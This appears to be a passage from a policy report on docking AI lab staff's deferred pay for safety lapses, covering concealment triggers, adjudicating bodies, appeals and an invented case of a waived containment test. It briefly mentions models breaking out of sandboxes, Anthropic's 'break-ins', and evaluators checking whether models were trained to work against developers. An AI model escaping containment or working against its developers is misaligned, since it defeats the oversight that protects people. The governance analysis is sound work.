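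The lab also cannot promise complete secrecy. It can refuse to use an interview in a pay decision, but a court or regulator might still demand the transcript. Labs already face subpoenas and lawsuits, so the lab should tell staff about that limit before they speak.

### Making concealment a trigger

Concealment could be a trigger even when the original lapse was an honest error:

> A person knowingly hides a reportable safety event, falsifies or destroys a record she must keep, misleads a safety investigation, or pressures someone else not to report.

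Hiding a known mistake is one of the fairest grounds for a pay penalty, because it is a separate choice from the mistake itself. The board does not have to work out how likely the mistake was to cause harm, so hindsight has less influence. Carrie Tolstedt's alleged obstruction of the Wells Fargo board, for example, would meet this trigger whatever one thought of the sales targets.

The penalty for hiding a lapse has to be large if concealment is hard to detect. If an engineer would lose $40,000 by reporting a lapse and has a 10% chance of being caught if she stays silent, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $400,000, which is her entire share award. Better audits would cost everyone less, because at a 50% chance of discovery the penalty need only exceed $80,000.

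Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Under the draft trigger, disappearing messages would count against someone only if they used them to hide a safety event or had a duty to keep the messages. A broader rule could turn an ordinary conversation with an outside assessor into evidence of guilt. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, and a lab should publish such rules before it adopts this trigger.

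A slow report, such as OpenAI's to Australia about the Medicare breach, may deserve a penalty for lateness, but waiting for complete information is different from hiding what one knows. The lab can make staff less tempted to wait by accepting a two-line first report and letting them correct it later without penalty.

### Whether executives could escape by confessing first

Senior people stand to gain most from a rule that rewards early confession. An executive often hears about a problem before anyone else and has lawyers who can draft a report to file the same day. A junior engineer may spend the ten days trying to find out whether she did anything wrong. The executive could then keep tens of millions of dollars in shares while the engineer loses her shares for reporting late.

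Excluding deliberate acts solves part of this problem. An executive who cut testing from four weeks to one would struggle to call it an honest error if her name is on the approval. She could still claim that she misunderstood the risk, so the lab should give less protection to anyone who had the power to fix the problem. If she reported the gap but let the release go ahead when she could have halted it, the report should give her no protection.

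A lab can also exclude any no-fault pay cut for executives from the protection, since a confession is no reason to waive it. Executives would then have slightly less incentive to report an incident that nobody else has noticed, so outsiders would still need to check for incidents.

Repeat use of the waiver also needs a limit. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, and a pilot with a recorded violation may be unable to use the waiver again for five years. A lab could set a similar limit for deliberate lapses. It should not do so for honest errors, because the staff who report their mistakes most openly would be the first to lose protection.

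Some people who deserve a penalty would still avoid one if the lab protected those who report their own lapses. Suppose staff commit 100 lapses and audits find 20% of them. If there is no protection and nobody confesses, the lab learns of 20 lapses and can penalise all 20. If protection persuades people to report half of the lapses, the lab learns of those 50 and audits find another 10, so it knows about 60 but can fully penalise only 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the lab responds to the 40 additional lapses it learns about. If it runs the missing tests and repairs the sandboxes, it may well prevent more harm than the lost penalties would have deterred. If nobody reads the reports, the lab gives up half its penalties without any gain in safety.

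## Choosing who decides

Applying a scheme's triggers means finding out what happened, deciding whether it meets a trigger, and setting the penalty. The Wells Fargo directors did all three, although one of them chaired the committee that oversaw risk.

There is a practical reason to give the last two jobs to different people. Suppose an engineer will lose $200,000 if a director finds that she skipped a required test. If the director thinks the penalty is too harsh, he may rule that the test wasn't required, and her colleagues will take his ruling as permission to skip it too. He would have less reason to rule that way if someone else set the amount and he didn't know how many shares she held. The investigator should not make the ruling either, because a person who has spent three months building a case will find it hard to see its weaknesses.

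### Four candidates

A lab could give these jobs to its managers, its safety team, a committee of its board or an outside body. The speeds in the table are rough guesses.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Exposure to the share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Knows the schedule, the approvals and the people | Lowest, since managers may have caused the failure | Days | High |
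| Safety team | Knows the tests best | Limited, since it works for executives it might have to judge | Days or weeks | High, if the lab pays it in shares |
| Board committee | Knows what others report to it | Better, if no member approved the release | Weeks or months | Moderate, if directors receive shares |
| Outside body | Knows little until the lab gives it access | Best, if it does not need the lab's business | Months | None, if it owns no shares |

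No single candidate suits all three jobs, because those who know most are also the least independent. The safety team can explain what a missing evaluation would have measured, but may itself have skipped that evaluation. If its members could also take away colleagues' shares, people would tell them less. A board committee usually has the authority to cancel an award, but it can act only on the information it receives.

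An outside body has no power over anyone's pay unless the lab grants it. The lab could do that in the award agreement by making a named panel's findings binding on both sides. In a serious case, an outside investigator could establish the facts with the safety team's help, the panel could rule, and the compensation committee could set the amount. This process would be too elaborate for a $10,000 bonus cut, which one director could decide alone if the employee had a right of appeal.

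The compensation committee could still undo a ruling by setting the penalty at zero. The scheme should therefore set a minimum penalty for each trigger, or require the committee to explain to the panel in writing why it set a lower one.

### How banks divide the work

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects every UK bank with more than £20 billion in assets, and some smaller ones, to have a remuneration committee. At the smallest banks, the whole board may do the committee's job. Each bank's procedure should specify who reports possible cases, who escalates them and who decides them. The PRA lets each bank choose who decides, so one committee may both rule on a case and set the penalty.

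Banks do have to involve their control functions, such as risk, compliance and internal audit, which should supply information and contribute to the discussion. If these departments are worried about someone's behaviour, they should have a significant say in that person's pay. If they are absent from the process, the PRA may take this as a sign that they lack the authority its rules require. When a serious risk materialises, the PRA expects both the remuneration committee and the risk committee to receive the relevant information. A similar rule at a lab would make it harder for directors to say they had not been told.

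The PRA also says that banks should pay control staff, such as compliance officers, in a way that doesn't compromise their objectivity. Variable pay should usually be a smaller part of their package than it is for the staff they check. An AI lab that pays its safety researchers mostly in shares does the opposite, and deferred cash would suit those researchers better.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

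OpenAI's board created this committee in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. At first it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left that September, when the committee gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at that time included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the retired general Paul Nakasone.

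The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and oversees safety at both. It had four members in November 2025, and Associated Press (2025) reported that it could halt a release it found unsafe. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If nobody has left since 2025, it now has five members. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

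The committee's power to halt a release does not extend to taking an employee's shares, so the company would have to give it that role in its award terms. The committee would also have a conflict of interest in many cases, because it could have stopped any release that later turned out to be a breach. For example, if it had found against the staff over GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have faced questions about why it had allowed the release.

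Christiano knows the technical subject better than most company directors, which would help him judge a disputed evaluation. As a former OpenAI employee, he would need to disclose any equity he still owned in the company before ruling on a case. He has already agreed not to take part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations in his government job.

### Anthropic's Trust, board and scaling officer

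Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent of the bodies at the leading labs. Anthropic designed it to have five members with no financial interest in the company, and it currently has four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic pays them for their time, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

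The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it has no role in an engineer's pay. Otherwise it advises, though it can reportedly also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer, which would help it obtain facts. If the board refused to act on a serious breach, the Trust could replace directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to settle one case.

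The Trust's independence is also limited. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Advisers who worked on the Trust's design write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the stockholder supermajority needed to override the trustees rises over time, so that overriding them becomes harder as the technology grows more powerful.

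The board has seven directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic says the Trust's appointees became a majority when Narasimhan joined in April 2026. He and Liddell, a former White House official, make up the safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its independence rules because the Trust controls the board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. An executive who could face a pay penalty therefore has some influence over who joins the board that would impose it.

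Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees how the company applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of noncompliance. In October 2024 the company gave this job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Few people would know more about a suspected breach, so he should give evidence on it, but others should make the ruling. Financial Express reports that outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in stock, while Kaplan held 242 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83.

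### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind relies on groups of its own staff. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, who led its responsibility work. Co-founder Shane Legg led an AGI Safety Council, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommended safeguards. Both councils could advise on whether a release had followed the company's framework. But their leaders were executives of the lab, so neither council could rule independently on a colleague's pay, let alone the chief executive's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have to assign those decisions to its own board or to outsiders.

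### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies agreed to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways.
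2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This resembles the structure a pay scheme needs. The internal team and the auditor could find facts, and the committee could rule on them. But the accord does not include penalties for anyone. A lab could rebuild a leaky test environment, report the repair to the committee and comply fully without reducing anyone's award.

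The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, so each company can choose who checks it and how. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A lab that wanted to go further could add a sentence to the committee's terms of reference requiring the committee to refer any suspected trigger to whoever rules on pay.

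### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator has access close to an employee's, observes training and talks to staff. Such an evaluator could learn that someone cut an evaluation short, which a tester who receives only a finished model might never discover.

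Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

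The worry has a precedent in accounting. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn that assessors who used to work at a lab may still hold its equity, or may hope for a job there. Accenture, as a large firm, can more easily afford to lose one client's fees than a small nonprofit can. But it would also lose the joint business, which gives Anthropic more influence over it than the evaluation fee alone would.

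METR, the nonprofit investigating Anthropic's four break-ins, avoids part of this problem. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it if models did so. Their findings about the models might never identify which employee approved a test or ignored an alert.

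The publication terms would be a greater obstacle in a pay case. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. What a manager knew on the day of a release is the sort of fact that comes out in conversation. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something was missing. OpenAI also cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

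Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions. It says it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI says it does not seek approval of full reports but does redact confidential information. The labs have good reason to keep trade secrets from rivals, but those secrets can also be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

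Evaluators are also less free than a court to disagree with the labs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that their funding and reporting lines remain unsettled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the test setting. An evaluator's view that a model is dangerous is therefore useful evidence, but a much weaker basis for a ruling than a finding that staff never ran a test.

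Audit laws, such as those in Illinois and California, prevent a lab from simply cancelling an audit, as it could under a voluntary arrangement. But after a compliance audit, the lab must still work out which of its staff were responsible. A pay panel should treat an auditor's report as the start of a case, much as it would treat a regulator's finding.

Evaluators should not also rule on cases, and the pay inquiry should not use what evaluators hear in interviews. The reasons are the same as those for keeping the pay inquiry separate from a learning investigation.

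### Which bodies could rule

| Body | Present powers | Possible role in a pay case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt a release | Could rule if the award terms allowed it, except on releases it had reviewed |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors; otherwise advises | Could appoint the people who rule |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Oversees and interprets the policy | Gives evidence |
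| Google DeepMind's councils | Review and recommend | Give technical advice |
| Board committee under the accord | Receives reports and ensures repairs | Could rule if the lab added this to its duties |
| Embedded evaluators | Examine models and practices | Supply facts |
| Compensation committee | Oversees executive pay | Sets the amount |

As far as is publicly known, none of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether a safety failure should cost someone pay. The two board committees come closest, but each would need new authority in the award agreements.

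### Directors who own shares or approved the release

A ruling can move the share price, particularly if it confirms that a lab released a dangerous model. Suppose publishing a ruling cuts Anthropic's share price by 5%. An outside director with $1.3 million of shares, the total of four annual grants of $325,000, would lose $65,000. Kaplan would lose about $1 billion, and a trustee would lose nothing. The penalty might return only $200,000 to the company, too little to offset these losses.

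Over many years and many cases, directors who own shares have reason to enforce the rules, because they also suffer if a lax lab causes a disaster. But in a single case where the danger has already passed, finding no breach is usually better for the share price. OpenAI's structure doesn't avoid this problem, because the Foundation owns a large stake in the company even if the individual directors own little.

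A second conflict of interest arises when a director voted for the release or granted a waiver, because she would be judging her own decision along with the employee's. If conflicted directors step aside, a small committee may have nobody left to decide the case. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, for example, has only two members. The lab should appoint substitutes before any case arises, since executives who already knew whose pay was at stake could choose someone sympathetic.

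A lab could combine these points in one clause:

A panel of three must decide within sixty days of receiving the investigator's report whether a trigger is met. No member may own the company's shares, do other business with it, have approved or waived any part of the release or test, or face a penalty over the same event.

The ban on shares would exclude most directors, so the panel would consist mainly of outsiders. At Anthropic, the Trust could choose them. thezvi describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its current members' backgrounds fit that description, so the Trust should pick at least one person who has run model evaluations. The lab would still pay the panel, but it could reduce the panel's dependence on it by appointing members for a single fixed term with fees it cannot cut.

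Executives may object that outsiders who have never shipped a model will demand impossible standards of care. That risk is smaller if the panel rules only on written triggers and cannot add new ones. A lab would also find it hard to recruit people who understand frontier models and have no ties to any company that builds them, so it may have to accept former employees who have sold their shares.

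### Appeals

An employee who could lose several years of savings should have one appeal, to someone who took no part in the first ruling. She could appeal on the grounds that the panel got an important fact wrong, used the wrong version of the policy, refused to hear her evidence, or set a disproportionate penalty. A complete rehearing would double the cost and give both sides a reason to hold back evidence the first time.

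In the worked case of the careful and careless employees, an appeal might protect careful staff with only a slightly larger penalty. The harsh adjudicator there blamed 90% of careless staff and 50% of careful staff after a failure. Suppose an appeal reverses half of the wrong findings and, by mistake, a tenth of the right ones. After appeals, 81% of the careless and 25% of the careful are still blamed. A careless employee then has an 8.1% chance of losing pay and a careful one a 0.5% chance, so the penalty must exceed $30,000 ÷ 0.076, or about $395,000, which is 5% more than the $375,000 required without an appeal. The careful employee's expected loss falls by nearly half, from $3,750 to about $1,970.

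Someone should also be able to challenge a ruling that clears an executive. She will not appeal it, and the managers who work for her are unlikely to. The head of the safety team or, at Anthropic, the Trust could have the right to request a review within thirty days.

Appeals need deadlines because the employee's awards stay frozen until the appeal is decided. The Credit Suisse managers waited more than three years for a final answer from the Swiss courts, and a lab might release half a dozen models in that time. An internal appeal can't stop an employee from going to court, but a fair one with a clear record may make her less likely to sue and the lab less likely to lose if she does.

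Even a final decision must also be reopened if new evidence appears. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to revisit its decision if it cut pay before it knew the full impact of a failure. A lab would need the same rule for cases like Anthropic's break-ins, where the company later changed its view of the cause. An employee should also get her shares back if a log turns up showing that she ran the test.

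### Reasons and publication

When a lab cuts an employee's deferred pay, it should give its reasons in writing, as UK banks do. It should state the trigger, the version of the policy, the evidence and any share of the fault that lay with others. The compensation committee should explain how it decided the size of the cut. The document should be specific, even though lawyers will prefer a vaguer one, so that the employee can appeal and her colleagues can learn which conduct to avoid.

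Publishing each decision in full would be unfair to junior staff, because employers could see the finding whenever they applied for another job. A lab could name executives, whose pay is often public, and describe other cases by rank, trigger and amount. In a team of four evaluators, colleagues will guess who was penalized, so the lab may have to hold some cases for a yearly summary. It should remove details that would help someone attack its systems or misuse a model.

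The summary should also count the cases that ended without a penalty, including those where the panel found a breach but the compensation committee took no deferred pay. Without these figures, a lab that punished two junior engineers and excused five executives could simply report that it had enforced its scheme twice.

The investigator also needs the right to publish, because the lab controls the evidence. Apollo's terms are a useful model. If a lab withholds a record, or redacts the passage showing who approved a test, the investigator should be free to say so and to explain how much this weakens the conclusion.

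## Setting the amount, with a worked case

Once a panel has ruled against someone, the compensation committee decides how much pay she loses. UK regulators have told banks what to consider when setting this amount but have not given them a formula.

### How UK regulators approach the amount

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects a bank to take account of everything relevant, including nine factors:

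1. the cost of fines and other regulatory action
2. direct and indirect financial losses
3. damage to the bank's reputation
4. the effect on its relationships with shareholders, customers, staff and others
5. the effect on profit
6. how long the event lasted, and whether its costs are still rising
7. how badly customers suffered
8. the cost of compensating them
9. non-financial effects, such as disruption to services

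In an earlier statement, the PRA (2013) listed only the first four.

Several of the nine factors overlap. If a bank pays customers £10 million in compensation, the payment is a redress cost, a financial loss and a reduction in profit, so a committee that scored each factor separately would count it three times. Most of the factors also describe harm that has already happened, which is a bigger problem for an AI lab. Skipping a test on a model that turned out to be harmless might score close to zero on all nine, even though it could meet one of the PRA's triggers.

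A lab would therefore have to add the harm that could have followed. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, comes closer to this. Its *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026) tells firms to consider the expected impact of a failure as well as the actual impact.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms behave. Its *General guidance on the application of ex-post risk adjustment to variable remuneration* (2023) sets a cut of "up to 100%" as the starting point when both personal responsibility and impact are high, and proportionately smaller cuts for lesser cases. The words "up to" weaken the guidance, because a committee could start at 40% in the worst cases and still claim to have complied.

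The FCA also wants firms to ensure that nobody profits from a failure. If a manager earned part of an old bonus through the conduct at fault, the firm should consider a further cut. It should apply any cut after settling everything else about the award, so that nobody can quietly restore the money later.

The FCA's *The five steps for penalties imposed on individuals in non-market abuse cases* (2018) sets out the five-level scale the regulator uses for its own fines on individuals. The FCA first takes away any financial benefit from the breach. It then adds 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of what the person earned from the job during the breach, or over twelve months if the breach was shorter than that. Deliberate and reckless breaches tend to fall in the top two levels. The FCA can then adjust the fine for how the person behaved afterwards, raise it if it is too small to deter anyone, and reduce it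 if the person settles.

A lab could copy the scale, but it would have to decide what the percentage applies to. Suppose two equally blameworthy executives each receive $4 million of shares a year from a four-year award. One joined a year ago and has $12 million unvested, while the other joined three years ago and has $4 million unvested. A fine of 30% of a year's pay would cost each of them $1.2 million. Malus at 30% of unvested pay would cost the newer executive $3.6 million and the other $1.2 million. Unvested pay is much easier to collect, but using it as the base penalises recent arrivals more.

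### A severity and responsibility grid

APRA recommends a severity scale that gives, for each level, example cases, any precedents and an indicative cut. The scale below is invented, and its percentages apply to unvested pay.

| Band | Invented example |
|---|---|
| 10% | Staff finish a required evaluation three days late, and it finds nothing dangerous |
| 30% | Staff skip a required evaluation, and a later test puts the model below the danger threshold |
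| 60% | The later test puts the model above the threshold, but another safeguard would probably have contained it |
| 100% | The later test puts the model above the threshold, and nothing else would have prevented serious harm |

The committee multiplies the band by a responsibility weight of 1, 0.5 or 0:

*cut = unvested pay × severity band × responsibility weight*

The weights are a coarser version of the scores for authority, knowledge and power to stop a release. A score of 37.5% would get the nearest weight, 0.5. But a score of 75% is halfway between 0.5 and 1, so the lab needs a rule for ties or should use the scores themselves in large cases.

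The band describes only the event, because the weight already accounts for the person. If a committee chose a higher band because an executive had acted knowingly, it would count her knowledge twice.

### The invented case

On 1 March 2027, an invented lab gives all its engineers access to a new coding model. The lab's test plan requires a containment test, in which testers count how often the model breaks out of a sealed computer in 100 attempts. If the model escapes ten times or more, the lab must add closer monitoring before anyone uses it.

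The executive in charge waives the test to meet a deadline, so nobody runs it. The waiver is a one-line message that includes no reason, substitute safeguard or expiry date, and the board never receives it. A reviewer objects in writing that the waiver is invalid. The release lead reads the objection and deploys the model anyway.

Nine months later, an engineer looks for the old result to compare it with the next model's. She finds it doesn't exist and reports this the same day. The lab runs the test on its stored copy of the model, which escapes six times in 100. That is below the threshold, so the case falls in the 30% band.

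| Person in the invented case | Unvested pay | Weight | Reason for the weight | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | $6 million | 1 | She waived the test and could have insisted on it | $1.8 million |
| Release lead | $2 million | 0.5 | He knew of the objection and could have delayed the release, but could not overrule her | $300,000 |
| Reviewer | $800,000 | 0 | He objected in writing, and the executive overruled him | $0 |
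| Engineer | $400,000 | 0 | She had no part in the release and reported the gap | $0 |

The cuts come to $2.1 million. If the executive had also received a $200,000 bonus for deploying on time, the lab should recover that separately, because otherwise she would keep a reward for breaking the rule.

### From the first report to the decision

| Day | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|
| 0 (1 December 2027) | The engineer reports the gap. The lab seals a copy of its records and starts the missing test |
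| 14 | The records confirm that nobody ran the test. The lab freezes the unvested shares of the executive, the release lead and the reviewer, and tells them why |
| 30 | The investigator finds the reviewer's objection, and the lab lifts the freeze on his shares |
| 60 | The investigator reports to the panel, and the lab sends formal notices to the executive and the release lead |
| 81 | Deadline for their replies |
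| 120 | The panel rules on the trigger and the responsibility weights |
| 134 (13 April 2028) | The compensation committee chooses the band, sets the amounts and sends written reasons |
| 164 | Deadline for appeals. If there are none, the lab cancels the shares and lifts the freeze on the rest |

The freeze adds $300,000 to the executive's penalty, because two quarterly instalments of $500,000 would otherwise have vested before the committee decided. The reviewer loses nothing from the freeze, because it ends the day before his next instalment vests.

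Each notice names the trigger and the version of the test plan, includes the evidence, and gives the highest band the committee could apply. It leaves out the engineer's name, though her colleagues may guess it. The executive and the release lead then have 21 days to reply and can submit their own documents.

In her reply, the executive points out that the model did no harm, that it later passed the test and that the deadline mattered to the company. The test result affects the band, which is why she faces 30% and not 60%. The lack of harm adds little, since when she waived the test she did not know how the model would behave. Her motive does not excuse her either. APRA warns boards against excusing poor risk outcomes on the basis of good intentions.

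The release lead replies that he was following an instruction. The panel accepts that he could not overrule the executive, but he could have asked the board whether the waiver was valid. His weight therefore stays at 0.5.

The written reasons to the invented executive could be as short as this:

> The containment test was mandatory under version 4 of the test plan. You waived it without giving a reason or arranging a substitute safeguard, and you did not tell the board. The model later escaped six times in 100 attempts, which is below the threshold of ten, so the 30% band applies. Your weight is 1 because you had the authority to require the test and knew that nobody had run it. The cut is 30% of $6 million, or $1.8 million. You may appeal within thirty days.

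If the lab had needed six months to rebuild the test, the committee could have made an initial cut of 10% and revised it once the result arrived, as APRA recommends in such cases.

### Three other versions of the invented case

**A no-fault cut.** Suppose the scheme takes 5% of unvested pay from everyone responsible for the release, regardless of fault, and this group holds $40 million of it. The lab collects $2 million, almost as much as before, but mostly from different people. The executive now loses $300,000, a sixth of her original penalty, and the release lead loses $100,000. If the group includes the reviewer and the engineer, they lose $40,000 and $20,000. The remaining $1.54 million comes from colleagues, some of whom may not have known about the test.

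The engineer would also have known that her report would cost her team $2 million, so the lab should at least exempt her. The FCA wants firms to focus on individuals and to use collective cuts mainly for widespread failings or to cover the cost of fines and redress. Neither reason applies here. This version does have the advantage that the lab doesn't have to find anyone at fault.

**Ambiguous wording.** Suppose the test plan requires the test before "deployment" but does not define the word. The executive argues that it means release to outside users, as it does in California's SB 53, and the panel finds both this reading and a broader one reasonable. If she honestly relied on the narrower reading, nobody should lose pay and the lab should rewrite the plan.

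Her message counts against her, though, because she had no need to waive a test she thought did not apply. If she had written "not required for internal use", the evidence would favour her. The panel therefore has to choose between $2.1 million in penalties and none, based on a few words she may have typed in a hurry. Compromising on the 10% band, which would take $700,000 from the two of them, would misuse the band, because it measures how serious a breach was, not how confident the panel is that one occurred.

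**Tripled equity.** Suppose the executive's unvested shares were worth $6 million when she received them and are now worth $18 million. A 30% cut takes $5.4 million and leaves her with $12.6 million, or 2.1 times the original value. She has much less than a colleague who followed the rules, but still more than she could have expected when she accepted the award. Even the 60% band would leave her with 1.2 times the original value.

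If the lab calculated the cut from the original value instead, she would lose $1.8 million, only a tenth of what she now holds. Cancelling 30% of the shares avoids the need to choose a valuation date, and the award should specify this method. The lab would still need a price for any shares she had already sold. The PRA's clawback rule, in its December 2023 version, refers to recovering "an amount corresponding to" the award, which leaves the valuation date open.

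If the share price rises, someone who is already rich from vested shares may not care much about losing unvested ones, and the grid cannot solve this problem. The FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual updates* (2026), a consultation that closed in August, proposed to make clear that the regulator may increase any individual's fine if it would otherwise be too small to deter her, given her income or net assets. A lab cannot see its executives' bank accounts, but it knows how many shares it has given them, so it could reserve clawback for those with large vested holdings.

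The table compares the executive's penalty in each version. The last column shows what could happen if the committee chose the next band up or down, or the panel read the rule differently.

| Version of the invented case | Executive's cut | Range of possible cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30%, or $1.8 million | 10% to 60% |
| No-fault cut | 5%, or $300,000 | 5% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% or 30% | 0% to 60% |
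| Tripled equity | 30%, or $5.4 million | 10% to 60% |

Judgment affects the result most when the wording is ambiguous, because the panel must then decide whether any penalty applies, and if one does, the committee must still choose a band. The penalty in the original case is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on the test's settings. If the testers had given the model twice as long for each attempt, it might have escaped twelve times, which would have doubled the executive's cut to $3.6 million. The lab should therefore fix those settings before anyone runs the test for a pay case.

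### Signs that a scheme is failing

Reviews of financial firms' pay schemes have found weaknesses that a lab could watch for. APRA's *Remuneration practices at large financial institutions* (2018) reported considerable room for improvement in how Australian firms designed and applied executive pay. According to Guerdon Associates' *APRA reviews bank, insurer and superannuation remuneration, and found it wanting*, the review found that executives rarely lost pay, even in some cases where junior employees did. In the UK, the FCA found after the 2018/19 pay round that some firms struggled to justify some of their pay adjustments, according to JD Supra's *UK Conduct Regulator Sets Out Approach for Annual Remuneration Round*.

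A lab's board should be concerned if it sees any of these:

- Junior staff lose pay over failures for which no executive loses anything.
- An executive who lost shares receives a pay rise or a special award soon afterwards, or staff insure themselves against penalties. The PRA requires banks to make staff promise not to use such insurance.
- Cases begin only after a journalist or regulator has discovered the failure.
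- Almost every case ends up in the lowest band, or the committee cannot explain why two similar cases led to different cuts.
- The lab has no record of cases that it considered and dropped. APRA recommends keeping one, because borderline decisions are the hardest to make consistently.
- Staff report fewer lapses after the first penalty, but random audits find as many as before.
- Executives grant more waivers, or mandatory steps in the safety framework become recommendations.
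- The lab penalises people for the same kind of failure year after year. APRA tells firms that rely heavily on pay cuts to look for the root causes.

Some of these have innocent explanations, so the board should ask for the reasons before it changes the scheme. For example, waivers might increase because a testing tool keeps breaking.

Four years without a penalty would reveal very little about whether the scheme works. If 5% of releases involve a breach and a lab makes nine releases in that time, there is a 63% chance (0.95^9) that none of them involves one. The board can learn more from reports, waivers and near misses, which are likely to be more numerous than breaches.
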